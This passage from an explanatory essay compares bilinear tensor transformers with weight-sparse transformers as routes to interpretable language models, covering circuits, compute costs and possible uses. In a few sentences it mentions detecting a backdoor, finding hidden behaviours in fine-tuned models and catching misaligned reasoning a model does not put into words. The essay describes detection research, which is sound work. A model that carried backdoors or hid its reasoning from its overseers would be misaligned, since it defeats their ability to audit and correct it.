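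Exact coefficients are valuable because they make a proposed explanation easy to verify, but finding the explanation is a separate problem. In modular addition, a successful case, the solution uses cosine waves and fits in a few lines of trigonometry. The weights contain everything needed to check it, but the eigenvectors of a single output don't reveal it, so a researcher had to recognize the waves. If a language model relies on many small heuristics, as Greenblatt found, a short explanation may not exist.

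### The price, and a rival that pays more

Bilinear MLPs give up little performance by the standards of interpretable architectures. In the available comparisons, their loss is usually about 1% higher than SwiGLU's, though none of those comparisons trained a bilinear model with more than a billion parameters. Riggs conservatively estimates that transformers that also replace softmax attention are 90% as efficient as normal ones.

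A rival design needs far more compute but has produced better circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The models still used GELU and softmax.

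The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of each model that could perform each one. At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models. The clearest circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 connections:

- In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
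- In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing quote.

Replacing every node outside the circuit with its average activation did not reduce the model's performance on the task, but removing the circuit's few nodes reduced it severely.

Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. This suggests the circuit could fail on long lists, which should dilute the average. The full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a failure from a mechanism and then finding it in other models is close to what advocates of bilinear layers hope to do.

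Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The main drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. They conclude that interpretable frontier models of this kind will be infeasible. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the "quote type" signal in one of these sparse models and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model favored the other quotation mark.

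Even in sparse models, most weights outside the chosen circuits are still poorly understood. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single MLP weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short program to describe those places, and tested the program on new text.

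| Model | Nonzero weights with a description that held up |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a dataset. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable description, but nine out of ten weights still had none.

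Bilinear language models have no circuit as complete as the one for closing strings. The hand-picked negation circuit leaves much of its feature's activation unexplained. The sparse models' success also counts against the first premise, because they became easier to interpret while keeping all their nonlinearities. This suggests that having few connections may matter more for interpretability than having polynomial ones.

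A model could have both bilinear layers and sparse weights. If a unit's weight vectors l and r each have three nonzero entries, the unit computes a weighted sum of at most nine products of inputs, and an analyst could list them all. No published language model seems to combine the two designs, so nobody knows whether the drawbacks would be as large as those of sparsity alone.

### Three possible uses

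#### Frontier models

The argument applies to frontier models only if every premise holds at full scale. A developer would need evidence that bilinear layers still perform well in models hundreds of times larger than those tested. The analysis would also have to find problems that methods requiring fewer resources miss. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* acknowledges that developers will have no incentive to adopt these models at scale if the models perform worse than standard ones.

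Equal performance might not justify adopting bilinear layers either, because interpretability tools for existing models are improving. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models, and neither use required a new architecture.

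At least one leading developer has shifted its priorities in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but now focuses more on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. A team working on that timescale has little reason to request an architecture whose benefits are still hypothetical.

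Exact comparison of two versions of a model is the benefit that ordinary networks are least likely to match. So far, it has detected a backdoor only in a small image classifier. Riggs doesn't think frontier models are the main reason to work on tensor transformers.

#### Small models for high-stakes tasks

Riggs puts more hope in narrow systems that do one job, such as helping to run an electric grid, a bank or a farm. If countries agreed to pause the development of general AI, they could still share the benefits of these systems without sharing algorithmic secrets. A performance penalty matters less for narrow systems, since an operator might pay twice as much for a small model it could trust.

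Certifying a grid controller, however, requires a much better understanding of the model. Explaining the three largest eigenvectors isn't enough, because the others could cause a failure. The operator would also have to keep inputs within a known range, since polynomials can grow very quickly outside it.

Bilinear models would also have to improve on simpler ones. If the inputs are named quantities, such as voltage and temperature, people can read the coefficients of a single low-degree polynomial directly. A deep bilinear network is worth using only if the simple model is too inaccurate and the deep one can still be explained. Nobody has demonstrated such a case on a high-stakes task, and Riggs says that tensor transformers are not ready to be presented as a safe alternative.

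The standard is lower for Riggs's other example, models of biological data. A researcher could use a bilinear model to form hypotheses about which genes regulate each other, then test them in a laboratory. Even a partial explanation would be useful if it led to good experiments.

#### Test beds for theory

Bilinear models are easiest to justify as test beds. Nobody has to deploy them, so a loss 1% or even 10% higher hardly matters. But they have to be complex enough to pose real problems, and results on them have to be informative about other networks.

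Some results don't require the models to share mechanisms. For example, a researcher who invents a method for splitting a network into simpler parts can test it on a suitable polynomial network, using tensor similarity to measure from the weights how closely the parts reproduce the original function. On an ordinary network, the researcher has to rely on sample inputs. The exact test is better for ruling methods out than for approving them, because a method that fails it is suspect on any architecture, while one that passes may still fail on SwiGLU.

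Even a method's failure on tensor transformers needs careful interpretation. Riggs treats these models as the easier case. Their algebra is easier, but they may not be easier in other respects. Bilinear attention spreads its weight over more positions than softmax attention does, so a method that depends on sparse attention could fail for that reason alone.

Claims about mechanisms need a closer resemblance between bilinear and ordinary models. The MLPs look promising, because SwiGLU and bilinear layers both multiply two linear maps. Riggs points out that a hidden unit in either layer can add or subtract its output direction, so one unit can represent two mutually exclusive things. The ordinary gated models that Oskin examined do use both signs heavily, with negative activations in nearly half the components behind a prediction. But SwiGLU applies Swish to one factor, and Swish never falls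 below about −0.28, so a large negative value has to come from the other factor. In a bilinear unit, either factor can make the product negative, and two negative factors make it positive.

Riggs expects attention to differ more than the MLPs do. A direct test, modeled on the nested-list example, would be to find a circuit in a small bilinear model, use it to predict a mistake, and check whether a SwiGLU model trained on the same text makes the same mistake.
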